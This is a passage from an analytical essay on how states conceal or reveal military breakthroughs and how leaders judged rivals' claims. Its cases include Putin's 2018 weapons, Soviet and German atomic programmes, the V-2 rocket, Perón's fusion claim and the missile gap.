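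A state's reasons to hide a weapon are just as strong. A state that reveals an unfinished weapon risks a preventive attack, and one that reveals a finished weapon may lose its advantage. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) focuses on "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic-missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet navy would make its boats quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

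A state that can find an enemy's submarines has no good way to use that ability as a deterrent. If it stays silent, it deters nobody. If it announces the ability without proof, the enemy will probably not believe it, and if it gives proof, the enemy learns what to fix.

Even so, states sometimes reveal such capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long examine how the United States handled its antisubmarine advantage during the Cold War. They argue that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated anyway and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Their earlier essay gives an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States in the early 1980s developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems. Nothing else could replace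 it and the Soviets could have closed the gap fairly cheaply, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. Other means could do the same job, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures.

Holmes objects that the choice is less stark, because a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long partly allow for this, describing how American officials in the 1980s let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes also notes that a weapon kept entirely secret may fail in battle because its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. This gives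 even the owner reason to be less certain of p.

### When a loud claim counts against itself

A state with a decisive secret weapon has reason to say nothing about it, so a rival's announcement can be some evidence that it has no such weapon. Suppose the leader's starting belief is still 10% and the bluffer's chance of announcing is still 0.6, but a state with the weapon would announce it with a chance of only 0.3. Among 1,000 such rivals, there would be 30 true announcements and 540 false ones. Hearing an announcement would lower the leader's belief from 10% to about 5%, while silence would raise it to about 16%.

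China hid its strength when it entered the Korean War, though it was hiding an army rather than an invention. In the autumn of 1950 American officials had to decide whether to advance into North Korea. China warned against it through propaganda and a diplomatic channel the Americans distrusted, but the Americans saw no mobilisation and no air-raid preparations in Beijing. They concluded that the risk of intervention was negligible. In late November the American command thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". More than 300,000 Chinese troops were already in North Korea, having marched over mountain roads and hidden by day.

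China's warning was true, but the Americans discounted it because China had done nothing costly to back it up. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that China did not try to deter the advance by revealing its army because the United States could have bombed the exposed troops and sent reinforcements. In his model, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand a weak one would. It gets less in negotiations, but if war comes, it fights an unprepared enemy. This can work because extra arms are worth their cost to the enemy only against a strong opponent, so the enemy does not buy them while it believes its opponent is weak. The absence of a costly signal therefore does not prove that a state is weak.

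A state benefits from hiding a capability when its enemy could do something useful with the knowledge. If the capability is finished and the enemy has no answer to it, secrecy gains little and gives up a lot of bargaining power, since a weapon wins concessions without war only if the other side believes it exists. Green and Long note that a new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns about it. A claim to already have such a weapon is therefore not suspicious in itself, although whoever makes it should be able to prove it. A claim that a decisive weapon will arrive in a year or two is more suspicious, at least from a government, because it warns the enemy while an attack could still stop the programme. Companies that need investors have reasons to announce early.

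### Russia's new weapons, 2018–2025

On 1 March 2018, seventeen days before a presidential election, Vladimir Putin told Russia's parliament about six new weapons and showed videos that included computer animation. The weapons included Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard, a missile-launched glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed; Kinzhal, an air-launched missile; Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone; and a nuclear-powered cruise missile later named Burevestnik. Putin said American missile defences could not stop them.

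Russia lost little by announcing these weapons, since they were meant to deter and most would work even if the Americans knew about them. But Putin also had an election and a domestic audience, so he would quite likely have given a similar speech even if several of the weapons had been far from ready.

The speech changed official American assessments very little. The Pentagon said it was not surprised, and its Nuclear Posture Review, published a month earlier, had already described a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. Over the following months, American officials told reporters that the cruise missile had repeatedly crashed in tests. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed five nuclear specialists, and the United States later said it had happened during the recovery of one of these missiles from the sea.

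Physical evidence supported Russia's claims better than its announcements did. In November 2019 Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors under the New START arms-control treaty. Economists distinguish this kind of evidence from cheap talk and study it with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work published in 1981. Such an inspection proves that a system exists, but not that it performs as its owner says. The Sarmat missile flew successfully in April 2022, but in September 2024 satellite images showed a large crater where its test silo had been.

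Russia first reported firing its Kinzhal missile in combat in March 2022, in Ukraine, and American officials accepted that it had, which settled whether the missile was real. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down over Kyiv with an American-made Patriot system, disproving the claim that no defence could stop it. Burevestnik, another Russian missile, became more credible over time. In October 2025 the chief of Russia's general staff reported that it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours, and Norway's intelligence service confirmed a launch.

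A foreign leader who dismissed all of Putin's 2018 speech as theatre would have been wrong about at least Avangard and Kinzhal, while one who believed all of it would have overrated Kinzhal. It took more than seven years of tests, inspections and combat to sort out the claims. That evidence was much less useful for judging whether the weapons would be decisive, but there was less reason to worry about that from the start. Russia could already destroy American cities with its older missiles, so even a complete set of working new weapons would have added fairly little to what it could demand.

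## What happened when leaders disbelieved a breakthrough that was real?

American officials could discount much of Putin's 2018 speech at little risk, but doubters in the 1940s faced weapons that nobody had built before. Soviet leaders hesitated over reports of an Anglo-American atomic bomb, and American analysts predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come years later than it did. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser suspected that a German rocket was a hoax, and captured German physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Because all four capabilities were real, these cases can show how mistaken disbelief works but not how common it is.

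### Moscow and the Anglo-American bomb, 1941–1945

In 1941, Moscow received a series of reports that the British and Americans were doing atomic research. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the reports were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into costly and useless work.

The reports became very detailed. A review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) in The Independent names John Cairncross, Donald Maclean, Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs among the spies who reported continuously on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Fuchs was a physicist working on the weapon itself. Beria still feared a trick, and told one intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

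Detail alone could not settle that fear, because British intelligence could have supplied as much detail as it liked if it had been running the spies. For a time Soviet officers did suspect some of their best British agents of working for London, partly because those agents delivered so much. Other evidence was harder to plant. In 1942 the young physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and argued that this meant the Americans were trying to make a bomb.

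Stalin decided to resume nuclear research that year, while German armies were advancing into the country. According to The New York Review of Books, officials first consulted several scientists without telling them about the spies' reports, which gave Stalin a separate opinion on whether a bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge in 1943. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), an American foundation, reports that he saw the intelligence but could not reveal it, so he passed it to colleagues as suggestions for promising research. Their experiments also tested the spies' information, since false technical claims would have failed in the laboratory.

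These checks led to a project, but a small one. Kurchatov's laboratory had only about a hundred staff in 1944, while the Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. According to the Carnegie Corporation's account, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were well informed but in no hurry, even when the Americans were about to test their first bomb in July 1945. A KGB officer attributed the lack of urgency to Beria's doubts. Later that month, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin showed little interest.

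Hiroshima ended the Soviet leaders' doubt, and two weeks later they created a special committee under Beria with sweeping powers over the atomic project. Stalin summoned Kurchatov on 25 January 1946, a date Lyons gives in *Stalin and the Bomb*, and told him that small-scale work was not worth the effort.

How much of the earlier delay came from disbelief is unclear. The story of Beria's fear relies heavily on a former KGB officer's testimony, and Holloway offers several explanations for the delay. A review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Beria began the atomic espionage and was the first to alert Stalin, in early 1942. Both accounts could be true, because Beria may have thought the bomb important enough to spy on but too uncertain to fund.

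The war is a competing explanation. A full-scale project would have taken steel, electricity and labour from the front for a weapon that could not be ready in time to stop the Germans. A leader certain that the reports were true might have made the same choice in 1942 or 1943. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten and this reason was much weaker, so doubt probably explains the last few months better than it does the early years.

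### Washington and the Soviet bomb, 1946–1953

American analysts never doubted that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they misjudged when it would have one. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

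The Soviet police guarded the programme closely, so the analysts had little direct evidence and reasoned from the supply of uranium instead. Prewar geological surveys suggested the Soviet Union had little good ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore elsewhere, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts concluded a lack of uranium would hold the Soviets back, whatever help they got from German scientists or spies.

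There was good evidence against this conclusion. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. In 1947 the engineer supplied papers showing three rail cars of calcium on their way to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account of production at Bitterfeld.

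That much calcium could have been enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947, ORE noted that the calcium seemed to point to two large reactors, but judged that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. It estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. Even that supply would have lasted nearly four years at 60 tons a month, ample for a first bomb, if the Soviets could have mined it quickly enough. The analysts trusted the surveys so firmly that they dismissed the calcium instead of treating it as a reason to doubt the surveys. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

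Steury also blames the analysts' habit of measuring Soviet progress by American experience, but that experience was a good guide to the time needed to get from a first reactor to a first test. The United States had taken about 31 months, starting in December 1942. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets might have only just started their first reactor, added a similar interval, and gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a single bomb. Kurchatov's first reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The worst-case forecast was only about four months late, mainly because it dated the reactor too late, while the "most probable" date was nearly four years late.

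Other officials had prepared for an earlier test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a way to detect foreign tests so that the country could avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor" (Burr 2009). In September 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, assigned the air force to build a detection system. According to a CIA journal article published by the National Security Archive, the system was running two years before anyone expected it to have anything to detect.

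On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes, and on 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, could tell Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. Further flights collected more dust, British aircraft sampled the same air mass north of Scotland, and the navy found debris in rainwater. An atomic explosion leaves a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at known rates, so chemists can work out when it happened. Los Alamos dated most of the radioactivity to within about a month. Other laboratories found that the bomb had used plutonium, and meteorologists traced the winds back to an explosion in late August.

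Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Three days earlier, ORE had issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date but not of the most probable one.

The Soviet government had hoped to keep its first atomic test secret so as not to spur the American programme. After Truman revealed the test, Moscow claimed to have had the bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that officials in Washington suspected this claim was propaganda. Within the same month, the American government had underestimated a real Soviet capability and correctly rejected a false claim about it.

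Truman seemed to take back the announcement in January 1953, a few days after leaving office. "I am not convinced they have the bomb," he told Robert Nixon, a news agency reporter, according to Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads*. Truman doubted that the Russians knew how to make the complicated mechanism work. The congressional committee on atomic energy replied that a board of leading physicists had unanimously judged the Soviet tests genuine. Stars and Stripes' *Eisenhower Silent on Whether Soviet Has Workable Bomb* (1953) reported that Truman's remark puzzled the physicists Harold Urey and Enrico Fermi. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it important to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a weapon that an aircraft could drop.

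Nixon quoted Truman accurately. In *Oral History Interview with Robert G. Nixon* (Hess, 1970), the reporter recalled that Truman had gone over the text word by word, approved it, and was delighted by the sensation. Nixon believed that Truman made the remark to avoid becoming a forgotten president. Groves's distinction had mattered in 1949, since the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. By 1953, after three announced tests, it was a weak reason for doubt. The remark is also poor evidence of how Truman made decisions in office, because he had responded to the Soviet test by approving work on a hydrogen bomb.

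### London and the V-2 rocket, 1943–1944

In November 1939 an anonymous correspondent sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German weapons research, which mentioned rockets and a test station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of its air defences, some officials suspected a hoax because they thought no one person could have known so much. Beria's spies lost credibility for the same reason. Much of the Oslo report turned out to be accurate.

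The British received almost no further reports of large rockets until December 1942, when an untested agent described trials on the Baltic. Other agents and prisoners of war supported the story. In April 1943 the Chiefs of Staff had Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, lead an investigation into whether the rocket existed.

The actual V-2 rocket weighed nearly 13 tons at launch and carried a warhead of about one ton some 200 miles. In June 1943, Sandys's third report put its weight at 60 to 100 tons and its warhead at two to eight tons of explosive. An earlier estimate had allowed for a ten-ton warhead. Officials calculated that one such rocket hitting London every hour for a month might kill 108,000 people.

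British experts overestimated the rocket's weight mainly because they assumed that it burned cordite, a solid explosive. A rocket's final speed depends on its exhaust speed and the fraction of its starting weight that is fuel. About nine of the V-2's 13 tons were alcohol and liquid oxygen. A cordite rocket's casing must be heavy to withstand the pressure of the burning fuel. If cordite could make up only half of the starting weight, the rocket would reach about 59% of the V-2's speed with the same exhaust speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would fly only about a third as far. To reach London with cordite, the Germans would have needed an enormous rocket, and the experts also expected a huge launcher.

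On 29 June 1943, Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, told a committee of ministers and service chiefs why he doubted reports of a German rocket. He found it hard to believe that the Germans would work on something so unwieldy, and he thought the story might be cover for another weapon, possibly a flying bomb. He also suspected a hoax because the rocket-like objects in photographs of Peenemünde stood in the open without camouflage. Cherwell was right that the Germans were unlikely to build a rocket weighing 60 tons, as the British had estimated, and right to suspect a flying bomb, which they were testing at Peenemünde. But he wrongly took problems with the British estimate as reason to doubt that the rocket existed.

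R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, answered the hoax theory with a circular about petrol coupons. A clerk in the German air ministry had sent it to the air force's experimental stations, apparently listed in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British knew to be important. A successful hoax would have drawn British bombers to Peenemünde, and the Germans were unlikely to invite an attack on a station they valued. The circular was an index in Jervis's sense, since the clerk had no idea that the enemy would read it. Jones told the story in a 1947 lecture, reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*.

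Jones was less accurate about the rocket itself than the lecture implies. The lecture contrasts the British rocket experts' estimate of 80 tons with the correct prediction of 12 tons by Jones's own staff, but his staff reached that figure only in August 1944. Their report of 26 June 1943, excerpted in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), gave a weight of 40 to 80 tons. It also said that the evidence ruled out a hoax, and that bombing Peenemünde was the only obvious immediate countermeasure.

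The committee sided with Sandys and Jones and approved the raid, although Churchill's own adviser did not believe in the target. It did not need certainty because Britain was already at war with Germany, so a raid could not start a war and there was no diplomatic outcry to fear. Bomber Command would have attacked some German target anyway, so choosing Peenemünde only meant giving up a raid on another target.

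Jones had told the committee that the station was one of Germany's two most important experimental establishments, so it was worth bombing even if there was no rocket. In the threshold test, this adds a gain that does not depend on p. Suppose d × s × L is 10 and the raid costs 5. If the rocket is the only reason for the raid, it makes sense when p is above 0.5. If wrecking the station is worth 3 in any case, p only has to be above 0.2, and if it is worth more than 5, the raid makes sense even if the rocket is certainly a hoax. An Israeli prime minister or an American president considering an attack in peacetime does not have this extra gain.

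On the night of 17–18 August 1943, 597 bombers set out and 40 failed to return. The raid killed 735 people, many of them forced labourers. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, from the official history of the Royal Air Force, puts the delay it caused at four to eight weeks, citing the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, while Jones thought it was several months. The Germans moved production underground and test launches to Poland. But many of the rockets then broke up in flight, a problem the Germans would have had to solve even without the raid.

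Cherwell still doubted the rocket in October, when he predicted that after the war it would turn out to be "a mare's nest". Walker (1967), in *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, attributes his doubt to jealousy of Sandys. Walker takes this explanation from Irving, whom an English court later found to have falsified evidence about the Holocaust, so it needs better support. Cherwell's technical objection accounts for most of what he said.

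By then, American engineering had changed most of the other experts' minds. Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, visited the United States in the summer of 1943 and learned that liquid fuels worked in rockets and that a pump could feed them to the engine, which removed the need for heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of returning, he had sketched a rocket about the size of the objects at Peenemünde. Ten of eleven British specialists then agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry at least a one-ton warhead 200 miles. But they still thought it had to be launched from a mortar, and the search for mortars wasted a good deal of effort.

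On the German side, Hitler watched an engine test in 1939 but was not persuaded that the rocket would soon matter. In 1943 he dreamed that it would never reach England and lost interest for a time. He changed his mind that summer after seeing a film of a successful launch, and apologised to the army officer in charge for having doubted the rocket.

The British remained uncertain until physical evidence arrived. In June 1944 a test rocket came down in Sweden, and British experts examined the wreckage. The Polish resistance sent fragments from the test site in Poland, and Allied troops captured documents in Normandy. On 10 August Jones reported that the rocket weighed about 12 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the air-defence history, describes a final error, this time an underestimate of the threat. As Allied armies overran the launch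 sites in France, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded on 6 September that London no longer needed to expect rockets. Intelligence officers at air-defence headquarters pointed out that the Germans could still reach London from western Holland, and German rockets hit the city on 8 September.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall, August 1945

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them, including the leading theorist Werner Heisenberg, had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

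On the evening of 6 August 1945 a British officer told Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission, that the Allies had dropped an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg did not believe it. He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it had not, he suggested that the Americans had made a new chemical explosive and given it a misleading name. Hahn taunted the others that they were all second-raters if the Americans had a uranium bomb.

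The Germans had considered a bomb during the war and judged it impractical. In his lecture, Jones attributes this partly to the Allied attacks on Norwegian heavy water, which, one German expert told him, prevented an experiment that might have shown the bomb was possible. Heisenberg also greatly overestimated how much material a bomb needed. That night he explained to Hahn a calculation that gave about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosion, when tens of kilograms would do. He therefore thought an American bomb would require an impossible industrial effort.

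The physicists accepted that the bomb was real after the BBC's nine o'clock news gave details of the project's cost and workforce. About a week later, Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a far better account of how the bomb worked. His data on uranium had not improved, but he looked for the answer once he knew there was one. Steury thinks ORE failed to account for the Soviets having the same advantage.

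The physicists had no decision to make, so the episode concerns experts rather than leaders. But Heisenberg also told the others that about a year earlier a German foreign ministry official had told him of a report that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and asked whether this was possible. Heisenberg had said no, with complete conviction. The threat was probably only a rumour, as the United States had no bomb in 1944. Still, the bomb was only a year away, and the government's best expert had based his answer on his own failure. Jones described this prejudice as the belief that "as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish". The CIA's *Scientific Technical Intelligence Analysis*, an article on later Cold War estimates, likewise warns of sceptics who had tried a similar approach themselves and failed.

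### Where the judgements failed, and whether it mattered

Heisenberg and Cherwell wrongly doubted that the capability was real, and Beria may have leaned the same way. ORE recognized that it was real but misjudged how close it was. The British officials who believed in the rocket wrongly expected it to be decisive. V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain over more than six months, roughly a fortieth of the number that officials had feared for a single month. Each rocket was expensive, and most landed well away from their targets. Cherwell was right to think the rocket was a poor use of German effort, but the Germans built it anyway.

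Earlier belief would probably have changed policy least in the British case. Sandys recommended the raid within about ten weeks of his appointment, and the bombers then had to wait for longer nights. By 1944 the Germans were launching rockets from small concrete platforms and roads that hardly showed in air photographs, so a correct picture a year sooner would mostly have spared the British the search for mortars.

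The Soviet Union could not attack the United States, an ally that was supplying it and fighting the same enemy, but it could race to build its own bomb. A lack of uranium held Kurchatov back for longer than a lack of ideas did, and a serious search for ore in 1943 might have brought the first Soviet bomb forward by a year or more. This is a guess, because the search would have competed with the war for workers and machines.

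The American error probably had the largest consequences. The discovery of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 helped to prompt NSC 68, the April 1950 government report calling for massive military spending. A correct forecast in 1947 could have started the argument over spending two years sooner. It might also have strengthened the small group of Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet programme before it succeeded, though the likely losses in a war would have been a reason not to attack even with a correct forecast.

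All three governments took some action despite their doubts. Stalin paid for a small laboratory, the Americans flew aircraft with filters, and the British bombed a research station. These steps made sense even if the breakthrough was unlikely to be real, and their value did not depend on the official forecast. If the air force had planned around the forecast date of mid-1953, it would have had no reason to sample the air in September 1949, and Truman might have learned of the Soviet bomb much later.

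## What happened when leaders believed a claim that was exaggerated?

Leaders also overestimated their rivals' technology. American officials feared a German atomic bomb that Germany had given up on building, and later a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Soviet officials feared an American missile shield in space that nobody knew how to build. When Argentina's president announced that his country had mastered nuclear fusion, some of the physicists who dismissed the claim still asked for money to study fusion.

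### The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible bomb and of German interest in uranium. The warning was accurate. That April, German officials had held a secret conference on uranium and banned its export. The chemist Paul Harteck had told the German War Office that the first country to use the new explosive would gain an "unsurpassable advantage", according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

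The exaggeration came later and concerned German progress. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton shows that by 1942 American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead, with estimates of its lead ranging from six months to two years. They had good reasons to think so, since Germany had excellent physicists, strong industry and a head start, and nobody doubted that Hitler would pay for a bomb. The thought of German superiority "drove them almost to panic", in a phrase quoted in a War on the Rocks review of Houghton's later book.

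By then the German programme was failing. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe made a miscalculation that ruled out graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. That left heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to stop publishing their atomic research. Their silence alerted Flerov in Moscow, but it also kept the Germans from finding Bothe's mistake in the journals. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale project. According to *Are you really in a race*, an essay on mistaken arms races, the physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

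The Allies knew that Germany had captured uranium in Belgium and wanted heavy water from the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, but knew little about what the Germans were doing with either. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain damaged the plant in 1943. The Germans quickly rebuilt it, which HistoryNet lists among the reasons for Allied worry. American bombers hit the plant later that year, and the resistance sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. The repairs were good evidence that Germany wanted heavy water, but a country doing modest reactor research would have wanted it too.

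These attacks are the only case here in which an exaggerated belief led to the use of force against the feared programme. But as with the raid on Peenemünde, the attackers were already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence of what Britain or the United States would have done in peacetime.

American secrecy made it harder to learn the truth about Germany's bomb program, because General Leslie Groves could not tell ordinary intelligence officers what to look for without revealing the American project. In the autumn of 1943 the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, suggested that the Manhattan Project run its own mission, code-named Alsos, whose scientists would follow the Allied armies through Europe. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), early hints came from two Italian physicists, who thought a German bomb would take at least a decade,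 and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who said the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944 the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind at the University of Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

Groves still wanted more proof. In April 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of the supply in Europe. He waited until then to tell Marshall that a German bomb seemed definitely impossible. A hidden factory could have explained the earlier lack of evidence, but it could not have run without the ore.

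The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Strasbourg, and its purpose had already begun to change. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled hearing Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat left Los Alamos after it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their programme. Most of the other scientists stayed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan.

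Groves also used the war with Germany to act preventively against the next rival, the Soviet Union. On 15 March 1945, at his request, 612 American bombers dropped nearly 2,000 tons of explosives on a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because Soviet troops would reach it first. The raid did almost no diplomatic damage, since the plant was on enemy soil.

*Are you really in a race* describes the Manhattan Project as a race against an opponent that was not racing, and suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The project cost 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year, which a peacetime Congress might well have refused to fund. But the decade is a guess, and the mistake was harder to see in October 1941, when Roosevelt approved the work. Germany did have a uranium programme then, and losing such a race would have been so disastrous that even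 a modest chance of a German bomb justified the money. The case for continuing the project unchanged after November 1944 had to rest on other grounds.

### Argentina's fusion claim, 1951

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentine scientists had achieved controlled fusion. Fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, but only at temperatures of millions of degrees, where any container would either melt or draw heat out of the gas. Perón's evidence came from a laboratory that the Austrian-born physicist Ronald Richter ran on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake.

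Foreign physicists mostly dismissed the claim. Richter was little known and had published no details, and nobody could see how the apparatus would hold such a hot gas. In the threshold test, p was close to zero. Argentine scientists inspected the laboratory in 1952 and found no sign of fusion, and Perón shut it down.

The announcement nevertheless helped prompt fusion research in the United States. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, doubted it but began to wonder how to contain a gas hot enough for fusion. He proposed confining it with magnetic fields inside a twisted tube, a device he named the stellarator. In July 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission gave him a $50,000 contract to study the idea. James Tuck, a British physicist at Los Alamos who also disbelieved Richter, soon had a small fusion project as well. In Moscow, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed magnetic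 confinement, and Soviet participants later recalled that the news from Argentina hurried their government into approving a programme that May.

Spitzer's proposal didn't depend on Richter being right, because the question of how to confine a hot gas was worth $50,000 even if the Argentine claim was false. The announcement prompted the grant but was not the main reason for it. The commission was then working on the hydrogen bomb and would probably have paid for fusion research within a few years anyway. Officials could reject the claim and still buy a cheap hedge, so someone who looked only at spending might have concluded that Washington believed Perón.

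### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, and Americans could track Sputnik overhead. They were excellent evidence that the Soviet Union could build a long-range missile, but they did not show how many it was building.

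On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He could have said this whether or not it was true, but a CIA paper written that June accepted it as fact, according to an essay by two of the agency's analysts in Bird and Bird's collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Successful missile tests had probably made the boast more credible.

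The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) shows how far the official estimates fell once better evidence arrived.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles (possible) | between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers (probable) | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | at the time |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, at only four launchers in one complex, according to a later American estimate published by the State Department. The United States had about forty ICBMs by then, so the gap was about ten to one in its favor.

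American analysts had learned a good deal about the missile's range and accuracy by monitoring its tests, but they had almost no evidence about production. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too dangerous to leave the space blank. They based their estimates on what the Soviet Union could build and what they thought it ought to want. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for better missiles.

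The CIA had made the reverse mistake over Soviet uranium in the 1940s. This time its analysts saw little sign of deployed missiles but refused to conclude that there were few. Whether a lack of evidence means anything depends on how thorough the search was. If ten launch complexes were scattered at random over the likely areas, photographs covering a tenth of those areas would miss all ten about 35% of the time, so finding nothing would prove little. Photographs covering half would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times.

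Until 1960 the United States had poor photographic coverage of Soviet missile sites. U-2 spy planes had photographed the main test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed, and President Dwight Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first fully successful CORONA satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. They had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes and ruled out many suspected sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

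Belief in the missile gap led to an arms build-up. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union with missiles and other strategic weapons, and put new money into science and student aid. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. His administration learned within a year that the gap did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

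*Are you really in a race* estimates that the scare brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years. Five years seems too long for development. Eisenhower had given the American ICBM top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and it flew its full range in 1958, so much of the work must have come before the scare. The scare probably had a larger effect on the number of missiles built.

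No American leader chose to attack before the supposed missile gap opened, partly because the analysts who believed in hundreds of Soviet missiles did not know where they were. A strike therefore had little chance of destroying them, and the Soviet Union could have answered with bombers, or with shorter-range missiles against Europe. American estimators thought that Soviet missiles would be most dangerous in 1961, when American bombers stood on unprotected bases, and that the danger would pass once the United States had missiles in hardened silos. Building those missiles and silos was quicker and far safer than going to war. Eisenhower also doubted the alarming figures, which had more believers in the press and the air force.

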